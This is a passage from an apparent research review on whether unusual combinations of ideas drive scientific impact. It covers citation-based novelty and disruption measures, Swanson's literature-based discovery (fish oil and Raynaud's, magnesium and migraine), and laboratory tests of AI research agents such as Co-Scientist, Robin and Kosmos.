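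The share of papers in each group of the table matters for whether science advances "mainly" through unusual combinations. In a sample of 10,000 papers with these proportions, about 500 would be hits. About 61 of those would come from the first group and about 256 from conventional papers without an atypical tail, which are much more common. Papers with an atypical tail would account for a little under two-fifths of all hits. So even if unusual combinations considerably raise a paper's chances of being a hit, most highly cited papers in human science don't have them.

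Teams made unusual combinations more often than single authors. Among papers with three or more authors, 49.7 percent included a tail of unusual combinations, compared with about 36 percent of single-author papers, and the bulk of their combinations were just as conventional. This fits the economists' view that teams help fill the gaps that the burden of knowledge leaves between specialists.

### Replications and the choice of baseline

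Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the analysis on almost 38 million papers from a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. The mix of high conventionality and an atypical tail had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, but its lead has shrunk. Its hit rate fell from 9.08 per 100 papers in the 1960s (82 percent above the background rate) to 7.37 in the 2000s (47 percent above). Ke and colleagues suggest that an established canon now has more influence on which papers become highly cited. The choice of database also affects the results, since their hit rate for the 1990s was 7.85, compared with 9.11 in the original study. But that can't explain a decline within a single database, and Uzzi and colleagues also found a decline.

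Boyack and Klavans did an earlier replication in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* (2014). They used 12 million articles and conference papers from a third database, Scopus, and calculated the expected counts from each journal's totals instead of shuffling references. They found the same overall pattern, but according to *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019), the mixed group had the highest hit rate in only 64.4 percent of the 243 subject categories they examined. They also found that three multidisciplinary journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4 percent of all atypical combinations. A geneticist who cites a genetics paper in *Nature* alongside one in a specialist journal is citing within a single field, but the pair can look unusual because *Nature* also publishes astronomy. Boyack and Klavans still considered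 the method sound.

Bradley and colleagues themselves objected to the baseline because its random swaps ignore discipline, so an article on entomology can replace one on quantum physics. Among the references in applied physics papers from 1985, one belonged to genetics before the shuffle and 1,496 did afterwards. In actual papers, about 80 percent of references in the physical sciences and 90 percent in the life sciences stay within the same broad area. Almost any pair of references from within a field will therefore look very conventional compared with this baseline, which probably explains why typical median scores are so high.

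When Bradley and colleagues shuffled references only within a field, the universal pattern disappeared. In immunology and metabolism research, conventional papers were more likely to be highly cited, but papers with a novel tail were not. In applied physics it was the other way round. Three fields are too few to overturn a result from all of science. The narrower baseline also measures how unusual a pair is among immunologists, for example, rather than among scientists in general, and the broader baseline is closer to the question of connecting distant fields. Still, the advice to write a conventional paper with an unusual part evidently doesn't suit every field.

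### First-ever combinations and their risks

In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, which excludes pairs that are rare but not new. They weighted each pair by how hard it was to make. The weight is 1 minus the similarity between the two journals' citation profiles, meaning the other journals that papers cite alongside each of them. Two journals that are usually cited alongside the same others might have a similarity of 0.9, so joining them adds 0.1 to a paper's score. Two journals with hardly any such overlap might have a similarity of 0.05, so joining them adds 0.95.

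Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018), in *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References*, summarise the results. Of 661,643 papers from 2001, only 11 percent contained a first-ever pair, and more than half of those contained just one. The most novel 1 percent of papers in each subject gathered fewer citations than others in the first years. Over a longer period, they were more likely to be among the 1 percent most cited, and they were especially likely to attract citations from other fields. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018), in *International Research Collaboration*, report that the same research group found novel papers more likely than others to be either heavily cited or ignored.

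Some of the later success may be built into the score. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) explains that a new pair of cited journals counts only if another paper cites the two together within the next three years. This rule removes accidental pairs, but it also removes combinations that nobody took up, which would presumably have lowered the average.

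Fleming had found a similar spread of outcomes among patents in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001). He treated technology subclasses as the components of an invention and used the inventor's previous patents to judge how familiar a combination was. According to Ke and colleagues, unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more.

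Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 inventions that use familiar combinations receive about 10 citations each. Of 100 that use unfamiliar combinations, 95 receive 2 citations and 5 receive 100, for an average of 6.9. Familiar combinations are the better choice for someone with a single attempt, but unfamiliar ones are better for someone who can make a hundred attempts and keep the best few. AI research agents can make many attempts cheaply, so the greater spread may be more attractive to a laboratory that runs them than to a scientist who must build a career on a handful of projects. But the laboratory gains only if it can tell the 5 successes from the 95 failures.

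### Outsiders who bring their methods with them

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise against a model's predictions instead of a random baseline. The model learned a map from past papers, placing keywords or journals that often occur together close to each other. It then predicted the following year's combinations, giving higher probabilities to keywords or journals that were close together and already popular. Given a real combination of biomedical keywords and a random one, it ranked the real one higher about 98 percent of the time. The lower the probability the model gave a published combination, the more surprising that combination was counted as being.

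Shi and Evans scored the surprise of a paper's keywords (its "contents") separately from that of the journals it cites (its "contexts"). The two scores are almost unrelated. For example, a paper by Altschul and colleagues that introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases had ordinary keywords for biomedicine, in the 15th percentile of surprise. But the journals it cited spanned computing and biology, which put it in the 97th percentile for context. The paper became one of the 15 most cited articles of all time.

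Among 19.9 million biomedical papers, those with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10 percent by citations. Papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely, and papers with both were about five times as likely. In these data, impact rises steadily with surprise, whereas the best papers in the study by Uzzi and colleagues were mostly conventional. The two findings may be compatible, because Shi and Evans gave each list of keywords or journals a single probability, and one odd item in a familiar list might be enough to make the whole list improbable.

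Shi and Evans then compared three possible sources of surprising work: scientists with unusual careers, teams that combine people from unusual backgrounds, and scientists who publish in a journal far from their usual ones. All three were associated with more hits, but the last, which they call an expedition, had the strongest link. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits, and expeditions were more likely to produce hits even when the scientists' careers and the make-up of the team were ordinary. In a typical successful expedition, a group from one field solves a problem for readers in another.

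This pattern resembles Schwartz's application of particle physics methods to evolutionary trees, and it depends on people with expert knowledge of their own field. It gives some support to Hanson's recommendation to carry tools from one field to another, but little to the idea that knowing a bit about everything is enough. An AI research agent has no home field, though a laboratory could ask it to approach a biological problem as a particle physicist would.

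Nobel-winning papers had surprising contents, but the journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans attribute this to disciplinary communities, which give out awards and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. Another possible explanation is that many of the most important discoveries are new combinations within a field. Among patents, where disciplines matter less, unusual contexts were a weaker predictor of success, and the most surprising patents were only about twice as likely as random ones to be hits.

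### The case for staying close

Kaplan and Vakili challenged the recombination theory in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (2015). Most studies use citations both to define unusual combinations and to judge their success. Kaplan and Vakili instead applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to the text of patents to find the patents where a new topic first appeared. These patents came more often from local search, which draws on a narrow range of nearby technology. Broad recombination was associated with economic value. One explanation is that people need to know an area well to notice anomalies in it. If so, connecting distant fields might be better for making ideas useful than for starting new lines of work.

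Studies of interdisciplinary papers also disagree about distance. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* examined 9.2 million such papers from 2000 to 2012. Wagner and colleagues report its finding that about 70 percent of pairings between disciplines were associated with higher citation impact, and that papers with statistically rare pairs of journals did best. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015) found nearly the opposite in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, a study of four fields. Papers that cited more disciplines had higher impact, but drawing on those disciplines more evenly or citing more distant ones was associated with lower impact. The result for evenness agrees with Uzzi and colleagues, since a paper split equally between two fields is not mostly conventional in what it cites. The result for distance conflicts with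 the thesis that the most distant connections are the most valuable.

Researchers also seem to have less impact when they move away from their earlier work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill and colleagues compared new papers and patents with the same people's earlier work and found that impact fell steeply the further they had moved. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when a biomedical researcher became more specialised by one standard deviation, the impact of their papers rose by 25.7 percent. The analysis compared researchers with themselves at other times, so the result does not simply mean that better scientists specialise. The reward for specialising shrank over a career but did not become a loss at any career stage in the data.

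Changing topics may be easier for established scientists. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switched less than their peers during roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more after that. Switching early might reduce productivity, or young scientists might switch because their first topic is going badly.

The pivot penalty is consistent with the success of expeditions because the two involve different moves. A physicist who publishes a familiar method in a biology journal reaches a new audience while still using their existing knowledge, whereas one who retrains as a biologist gives up much of that knowledge. Researchers may therefore gain from reaching a new audience but lose from abandoning their specialism.

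### Unusual combinations and disruption

Citation counts do not distinguish a paper that extends earlier work from one that replaces it. The disruption score was designed to do so. It compares later papers that cite only the paper in question with those that also cite its references:

D = (papers that cite it alone − papers that cite it and its references) / all papers that cite it, its references or both

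If 6 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 2 cite both, and 2 cite only the references, the paper's disruption index (D) is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point.

*New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021) applied this score to papers in Microsoft Academic Graph. It classed a paper as highly atypical if its median pair scored below zero, and 2.3 percent of papers met that test. About 61 percent of these papers were disruptive, compared with 36 percent of conventional ones. Judged by disruption, the best papers are unusual throughout, rather than mostly conventional with an unusual part. A laboratory's choice of combinations might therefore depend on whether it wants highly cited results or new directions.

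New directions also take longer to recognise. Disruption scores typically took ten years to settle, and atypical papers kept attracting bursts of attention after interest in conventional ones had faded. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which cited journals of geophysics and chemical physics together, had a disruption score of about 0.2 at first, nearly 0.8 after ten years and 0.96 by 2018. Evaluating papers after three or five years would miss much of this later change.

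These results are weaker than the comparison of 61 and 36 percent suggests. Across all papers, the correlation between a paper's typicality and its disruption was only −0.05, and the link was weaker in biology, chemistry and physics than in computer science and engineering. Some of the correlation may also come from how the score is calculated. Later authors who cite a paper will probably also cite several of its references if those references form a tightly linked literature, which lowers D, but not if the references are scattered across work that lacks a common readership.

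In *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025) directly examined whether the references in each of 53.8 million papers cite one another. They took the share of a paper's references that cite none of the others and subtracted the share that cite at least one. If eight of ten references cite none of the others, the result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Papers with higher values were more disruptive, even when Yu and colleagues controlled for unusual pairs of journals. These papers also received fewer citations and received them later. Two papers from the same field can be independent in this sense, so opportunities for disruptive work may exist even within a single discipline, wherever nobody has linked two findings.

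### Whether the scores measure novelty

All of this assumes that a reference list shows where an idea came from. Tahamtan and Bornmann asked researchers who had written landmark papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, how they got their ideas. The researchers mostly described practical problems they had to solve and conversations with colleagues, including people from other disciplines. They used the literature more to place an idea in the field than to find it. The sample was small and unsystematic, but research on patents has produced similar results. In one Japanese survey that Tahamtan and Bornmann cite, scientific references had been essential to only 18 percent of the inventions whose patents cited any. Citation data can therefore miss a connection between fields that led to an idea, or include an unusual reference that played no part in it.

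Bornmann and colleagues checked the scores against expert opinion on F1000Prime, a service where biomedical scientists recommend papers and apply tags such as "new finding" or "novel drug target". They tested a variant of the score by Uzzi and colleagues that divides the observed count of a journal pair by the count expected from the two journals' overall frequencies. When this score rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of "new finding" tags rose by 7.47 percent. The score for first-ever pairs agreed with the experts on only some tags, and Bornmann and colleagues questioned its use.

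Later checks against experts' tags support several novelty scores, but for different kinds of novelty. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), one version of a score based on distances in a network was about 14 percent higher for papers tagged as interesting hypotheses and 9 percent higher for new drug targets, but not significantly higher for new findings. Shi and Evans found that surprising keywords went with new findings and drug targets, while surprising journals went with interesting hypotheses, technical advances and controversy. The tags cover only papers that an expert chose to recommend, and 74 percent of the recommended papers in Shi and Evans's sample were already hits.

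In physics, Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested the measures on 230,854 articles, partly by using Nobel Prize-winning research. *New and atypical combinations* reports that counting first-ever combinations hardly separated novel papers from others, and that atypicality overlapped with interdisciplinarity. This overlap is a defect in a measure of novelty, but it is less of a problem for studying connections between fields, because a score that picks up interdisciplinary work is at least measuring something close to the distance between fields.

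Researchers have often validated novelty scores against citations or peer reviewers' ratings. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, criticise this practice and show that even reviewers' direct ratings of novelty at a machine learning conference partly reflect their opinion of a paper's quality. Researchers who accept a novelty score because it predicts citations also can't use it as independent evidence that novelty leads to citations, since that would be circular.

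Liu and Zhai also tested ten automatic systems, including novelty checks built for AI scientists. The systems could generally recognise an idea repeated in similar wording, but often missed one repeated in a different conceptual form. Fields often have their own names for the same concept, so such a system could easily mistake a translation between two fields for a discovery.

### What the records leave out

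Citations partly measure the size of a paper's audience. Wagner and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectation, international teams made more conventional combinations. International papers still receive more citations, possibly because authors from several countries reach more readers. A paper that joins two fields also has two groups of potential readers, so it may receive more citations than an equally valuable paper in one field.

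Some kinds of novelty also attract more citations than others. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) argues that work that rearranges or consolidates existing knowledge tends to be cited more than work that extends the frontier. In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues studied 15,322 articles from *Nature Communications*. They found that papers with new results alone had 43 percent higher odds of being among the 1 percent most cited than papers that were also new in theory and method. They classified the articles with a language model and acknowledge that some classifications will be wrong. Both studies suggest that being highly cited is a poor guide to how far a paper advanced its field.

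Failed projects are a larger gap in the citation data, because most of them never become papers. Wagner and colleagues quote an earlier conclusion that the extra reward for innovative work does not make up for the risk of failing to publish.

| Type of project | Started | Published | Hits per 100 papers | Hits per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby ideas | 1,000 | 800 | 5 | 40 |
| Distant ideas | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 |

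In these invented figures, projects that made distant combinations were half as likely to produce a hit, but citation data would make them look twice as good. The distortion is probably greatest for expeditions, since an outsider must first persuade reviewers in a distant field.

If much of the pivot penalty comes from having to learn a second field and losing touch with the first, it should be smaller for an AI research agent, which is already trained on both. But reviewers may still resist an idea that conflicts with what they know, and experiments that need equipment from two laboratories are still hard to arrange.

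Scientists also choose which fields to combine. A physicist usually turns to biology because a particular problem looks suitable, so the combinations in published papers are probably better than the average pair of distant ideas. An agent that searched every pair would include many that scientists had sensibly rejected and some that nobody had been in a position to consider. Citation records contain neither kind, so researchers would have to propose and test some of these neglected pairs to learn how useful they are.

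## Finding unmade connections in the literature and testing them

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began proposing new hypotheses by linking published findings that nobody had yet put together. This work began the field of literature-based discovery. If one group of papers links A to B and another links B to C, then A may affect C, even if no paper mentions both. Swanson did the early work by hand, and later software did much of the searching. Laboratories have recently tested connections proposed by AI research agents.

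### Fish oil and magnesium

In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, recounts how Swanson linked the condition to fish oil. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Papers on fish oil, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that it made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another link, through platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of papers were distant in the sense that they did not cite each other, but their subjects were fairly close, since both dealt with blood circulation.

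*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports an early trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed the patients' fingers to cold and timed how long blood kept flowing. After six weeks, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. Five of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. These groups were so small that different results in two or three patients could have erased the difference.

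Later evidence did not strengthen the case for fish oil, so the best-known example of literature-based discovery remains a reasonable hypothesis with weak clinical support. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covered three trials of essential fatty acids, which include fish oil's active ingredients, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials it reviewed were old and of poor quality, so they don't rule out an effect.

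In 1988, Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. He found eleven indirect connections between the literature on magnesium and the literature on migraine. One involved spreading depression, a wave of disturbed electrical activity that crosses the surface of the brain and may cause the visual disturbances some patients have before a headache.

But a few researchers had already made the link directly. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, describes a 1973 German article by Vosgerau, who had stopped migraine attacks in ten patients by injecting a magnesium compound. Only two articles cited it in the next fifteen years. In the ten years after Swanson's original paper on the link, about 57 articles cited Vosgerau or two other early reports, and all but two of them also cited Swanson. He guessed that in 1973 nobody knew enough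 about how magnesium could affect migraine for the finding to attract interest. If so, he mainly contributed possible mechanisms for a result that doctors had overlooked. An AI model that has read old and obscure papers could do the same, which might be as useful as connecting ideas for the first time.

The trials of magnesium are more encouraging than those of fish oil, though still mixed. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, combined 14 trials of various supplements. Magnesium reduced the severity of migraines by 3.56 points on a ten-point scale, but with so few patients the true figure could be from about 0.5 to 6.5. Attacks also fell by 0.82 a month, but this was not statistically significant. Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium and Migraine*, reported that three of eight earlier reviews found no clear benefit. Results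 were better for magnesium given into a vein during an attack, which is closer to what Vosgerau had tried. Ten of twelve trials of this treatment were favourable, though most were small.

### What Swanson knew that was not in the papers

Swanson chose to study diseases he had himself. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's syndrome and often suffered from migraines. He was also a keen runner with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and in 2006 he proposed that endurance athletes have a higher risk of it. He knew from experience which questions mattered, and that experience probably helped him judge which links were plausible.

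The search is harder for a program that lacks this knowledge. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automatic search for everything that shared intermediate links with each disease. Ranked by the number of shared links, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A statistic that adjusted for how common each term was put them lower still, at 1,512th and 458th. The lists included relationships that doctors already knew about, so not every item above fish oil was a competing hypothesis, but a researcher working down from the top would probably have given up long before reaching fish oil.

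Other programs have done far better on the same problem. The program in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only pre-1988 records and ranked magnesium between first and fifth for migraine, depending on the ranking rule and filters. But its designers knew the answer in advance and could see which settings produced it. According to Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), the field relied on Swanson's two examples and a few others to evaluate its methods for more than three decades. A method can do well on so few cases and still be bad at finding new connections.

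Swanson also tried searching at random. He counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in the index of medical literature, which make more than 300 million pairs. In a sample of 846 pairs, 789 had no articles linking the disease and the substance. Because most pairs have no published link, the lack of one is little evidence of a missed opportunity.

### Testing a system on papers it has not seen

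To test more than a few famous cases, researchers began giving a system only the literature up to a certain year, asking it to predict new links, and checking whether those links appeared in later papers.

*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes an influential 2019 study by Tshitoyan and colleagues, who trained a program on 3.3 million materials science abstracts to map words so that those used in similar contexts lie close together. They then ranked materials by their closeness to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. The 50 highest-ranked materials were on average eight times as likely as a random material to become the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. They were only three times as likely as materials whose calculated electronic structure already made them plausible candidates, so much of the program's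 apparent success came from avoiding unsuitable materials. The method also favoured short distances by design, because it picked the materials already closest to the target word.

The test has a more basic weakness, because two terms can appear in the same paper without anyone having discovered anything. Elicit notes that many new pairings are trivial, such as a disease and "inflammation". The test also counts a correct link as a mistake if nobody investigates it, and this error matters even more for neglected connections.

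Suppose, with invented figures, that a system trained on papers up to 2010 proposes 100 links, and that 30 of them appear in papers by 2020. Of those 30, 25 are trivial and 5 are real discoveries. Of the other 70, 68 are worthless and 2 are correct but unexplored. A test that counts the links published by 2020 would give the system a success rate of 30 percent, although only 7 percent of its links were valuable. It would also count the 2 correct but unexplored links as failures, when finding such links is the main purpose of the search.

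The test thus partly measures how well a system predicts what scientists will do next. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans used this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). Their model connected each paper's topics to its authors to account for which scientists were well placed to make a link. For example, a chemist who has studied a certain material and has co-authors who work on thermoelectrics is well placed to connect the two. Adding this information improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 percent over models that used only the content of papers, with the largest gains where the literature was sparse.

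Sourati and Evans also looked for promising links that no scientist was well placed to make. They judged these mainly by calculated scores, because later papers could not confirm links that people were unlikely to explore. Rahaman's proposal to search for ideas outside the reach of existing communities has the same aim. Both approaches favour the connections that hidden papers are least useful for testing.

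Large language models are harder to test on past discoveries, because a model trained on text from 2025 has probably learned about a discovery from 2020, even if a researcher gives it only papers from before 2010. Elicit reports that nobody can reliably remove part of what a trained model has learned, and that training a new model for each cut-off year costs more than academic researchers can afford. Researchers therefore need unpublished results or new experiments to test such a model properly.

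### How many false connections a search turns up

Experiments are expensive, so the number of candidate connections matters. *Toward Auto-Research* (Wang and Luan, 2026) searched for analogies among 17,650 papers, which form about 156 million pairs.

Nobody knows how many of these pairs would lead to something useful. If one in a million did, there would be about 156 useful pairs. Suppose a filter, such as a language model that judges each pair, kept all of those and wrongly passed 1 percent of the rest. It would also pass about 1.56 million useless pairs, so only about one in 10,000 of the pairs that passed would be useful.

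Running the remaining candidates through more filters of the same quality would help a great deal if the filters' errors were independent. The costs below are based on an assumed $10,000 per laboratory test.

| Independent filters | False pairs left | Useful pairs left | Cost of tests per useful pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 million | 156 | $100 million |
| 2 | 15,600 | 156 | $1 million |
| 3 | 156 | 156 | $20,000 |

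Language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, especially if they have similar training. Wang and Luan give an example of the kind of unrelated pair that several models could wrongly accept because the papers share a word. In a paper on circuit design, "mechanism" means a step in solving equations, while in a paper on aligning images it means a way of transforming features. If one in ten of the false pairs that pass the first filter would also pass every later one, about 156,000 would remain however many filters were added, and each useful pair would cost around $10 million to find.

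Judging the candidates would cost much less than testing the false connections that the judge lets through. Wang and Luan's judge writes about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each candidate, so judging all 156 million pairs would take 156 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.56 million, plus the cost of reading the papers. Branwen's "daydreaming tax" may therefore be affordable for a collection of this size.

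Wang and Luan narrowed down the pairs of papers before judging them, keeping those in which a method, its problem and its measure of success were related in similar ways. This left 163 candidates that linked different areas, and a language model rejected all but nine. The highest-scoring of the nine connected two papers that used the same kind of AI model to generate three-dimensional shapes, so it barely linked different areas. The next applied one climate model's assumption about how long gases stay in the atmosphere to another climate model. The scores measure how plausible a connection looks, and experiments would have to show whether these nine are useful.

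The same system found 13,951 opportunities within areas, 86 times as many as between them. Wang and Luan take this as evidence that their method removes false analogies, but the system searched for the two kinds in different ways, so the ratio can't show how rare good connections between areas are.

A human researcher can make the search far easier by choosing the question. If one paper in the collection describes the problem, only 17,649 pairs include that paper. Suppose one of those pairs is useful. A filter that keeps it but wrongly passes 1 percent of the others leaves about 176 false pairs, so about one in 177 of the pairs that pass is useful, instead of one in 10,000. Swanson did something similar when he started from his own illnesses.

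### Proposals that reached the laboratory

The clearest clinical success of literature-based discovery came before AI research agents. According to Elicit, the company BenevolentAI searched in January 2020 for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19. Within two days, it had used a network of facts drawn largely from the literature to narrow 378 candidates to six. Its researchers chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, because it was safe and acted on a protein that helps regulate how viruses and other material enter cells. Patients who received it in a trial recovered faster and fewer of them died, and US regulators authorised its emergency use that November. The discovery applied knowledge from rheumatology to a viral infection, connecting fields further apart than those most later systems have connected. The researchers also had a single urgent disease to work on and a short list of approved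 drugs.

Two newer systems appeared in *Nature* on the same day in May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes three laboratory tests of the agents' ideas. Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to choose the next step.

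| System and problem | What people supplied | What the proposal joined | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | The disease, and the choice of 5 drugs from 30 | Existing drugs and a blood cancer | Cancer cells in a dish | 3 of 5 killed the cells |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | The disease and the general type of mechanism | Drugs that affect gene regulation and a liver disease | Miniature livers grown from human cells | 2 of 3 types of target worked |
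| Co-Scientist, gene transfer in bacteria | A precise question and background reading | Findings from one area of microbiology | Comparison with unpublished experiments | The top-ranked idea matched |
| Robin, an eye disease | The disease and the laboratory work | A drug for one eye disease and another eye disease | Retinal cells in a dish | The drug worked in the cells |

Google DeepMind (2026) presents Co-Scientist as a way to help researchers connect disparate facts. But none of these proposals joined subjects as distant as astronomy and breast screening. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observes that both groups presented only biological data, and that most of the hypotheses proposed a particular drug for a particular disease. Finding a new use for an approved drug is valuable because doctors already know a lot about its safety.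 But the agent has a short list of drugs to choose from and a cheap first test, so success at this task is weak evidence of how well agents would do in open-ended searches across science.

#### Leukaemia drugs

In the leukaemia test, experts looked at the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals and picked five to test in the laboratory. Three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells, and Gottweis and colleagues report effects at concentrations that doctors could realistically reach in patients. The test had no comparison group, so this result is hard to interpret. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, and the experts might have done as well with their own list. A fairer test would have mixed the system's proposals with drugs that experts chose unaided, and hidden each drug's source from the people running the experiments. Nature Asia notes that the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical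 and clinical assessment.

#### Liver fibrosis

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared drug targets suggested by Co-Scientist with targets chosen by a scientist. The team asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the genes themselves, in liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. It suggested drugs against three types of target. Co-author Gary Peltz picked two other targets after reading the literature. The team then tested the drugs on miniature livers grown from human stem cells and treated with a protein that causes scarring.

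Drugs against two of the system's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. Drugs against the third target were toxic and did not reduce scarring, and drugs against Peltz's two targets did not reduce it either. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that was among the successes, also reduced by 91 percent the changes in DNA packaging that the scarring protein caused.

The system did better than the scientist, but five targets are too few to show that it is better at choosing them. If two of the five targets work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues write that laboratory experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses, which overstates the results unless "verified" only means "tested".

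The system may also have done little to connect the two fields. Guan and colleagues had already connected gene regulation with liver scarring in their question, and the system chose targets within that overlap. In a 2025 New Scientist article, Michael Le Page quoted Steven O'Reilly, a researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, as saying that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. The result may still matter to patients, because earlier animal and cell models of the disease had been poor guides to what works in people, but much of its value would then come from testing the drugs on miniature livers.

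#### Gene transfer in bacteria

The third test came closest to a proper hidden-paper test. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These stretches carry genes for their own protein shell but not for a tail, which a phage needs to attach to a bacterium and inject DNA. A phage can usually infect only certain bacteria, yet the same stretches are found in many species. The team had worked out why but had not published the answer.

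The team gave Co-Scientist the question and some published background. According to Elicit, it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's own first: the DNA takes tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria. The answer had not been published, so the system could not simply have retrieved it.

There is a dispute about how much of the answer had already been published. Le Page reported that the background included a 2023 paper from the same team, which had shown that these stretches of DNA take tails from phages. The remaining step was to suppose that they take tails from phages of different species. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

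Both accounts can be true. Literature-based discovery tries to put published pieces together, so the earlier publication doesn't make the result worthless. But the main pieces came from one specialism, and an important one came from the team that asked the question. The test therefore shows that the system could take a short step that experts considered important, not that it could connect communities that do not read each other. The often-quoted contrast between years of human work and a couple of days of computing is also misleading, because the team spent much of those years on experiments to establish the answer.

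#### Robin and an eye disease

Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye deteriorate. It proposed helping a layer of retinal cells clear away debris and selected drugs that might do so. Human researchers ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data. The best-known result is ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, another eye disease. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* also lists a second active compound, KL001, and a follow-up experiment in which the gene *ABCA1*, a possible new drug target, became more active in the treated cells.

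Robin could learn from each round of experiments, which neither Swanson's method nor a filter on pairs of papers can do. This may solve the screening problem better than improving how models read papers, because an experiment can reveal a mistake that every language model shares. The published study also included tests in cells taken directly from human retinas (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*), but no patient has been shown to see better as a result.

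In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers say that its discovery is not yet a leap like "move 37", with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. Andrew White, one of the makers, welcomed comments that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they meant that people found it believable. Many good hypotheses look obvious afterwards, so the comments are weak evidence against Robin. But eye specialists already knew the drug and also treat the disease, so connecting the two did not require a system that had read all of science.

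All of these tests used models that are now old. Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, and Gottweis and colleagues expect it to improve with newer models. Better models could make more distant connections without any change to the rest of the system. But they would not speed up cell experiments or clinical trials much, so evidence about those connections may arrive long after the models that proposed them are obsolete.

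### Kosmos and the weakest step

Users give Kosmos, a later system from the team behind Robin, a goal and a dataset that scientists have already collected. Wang and Luan describe runs of about 12 hours in which it analyses data, searches the literature and generates hypotheses in parallel. *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the system, highlights seven findings in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three reproduced results that human researchers had already reached but that Kosmos had not seen during its run, and four were new. Kosmos covers many fields, but each run starts from the data and questions of a single field.

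Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4 percent of them accurate. The rate varied with the kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines and interprets findings | 57.9% |

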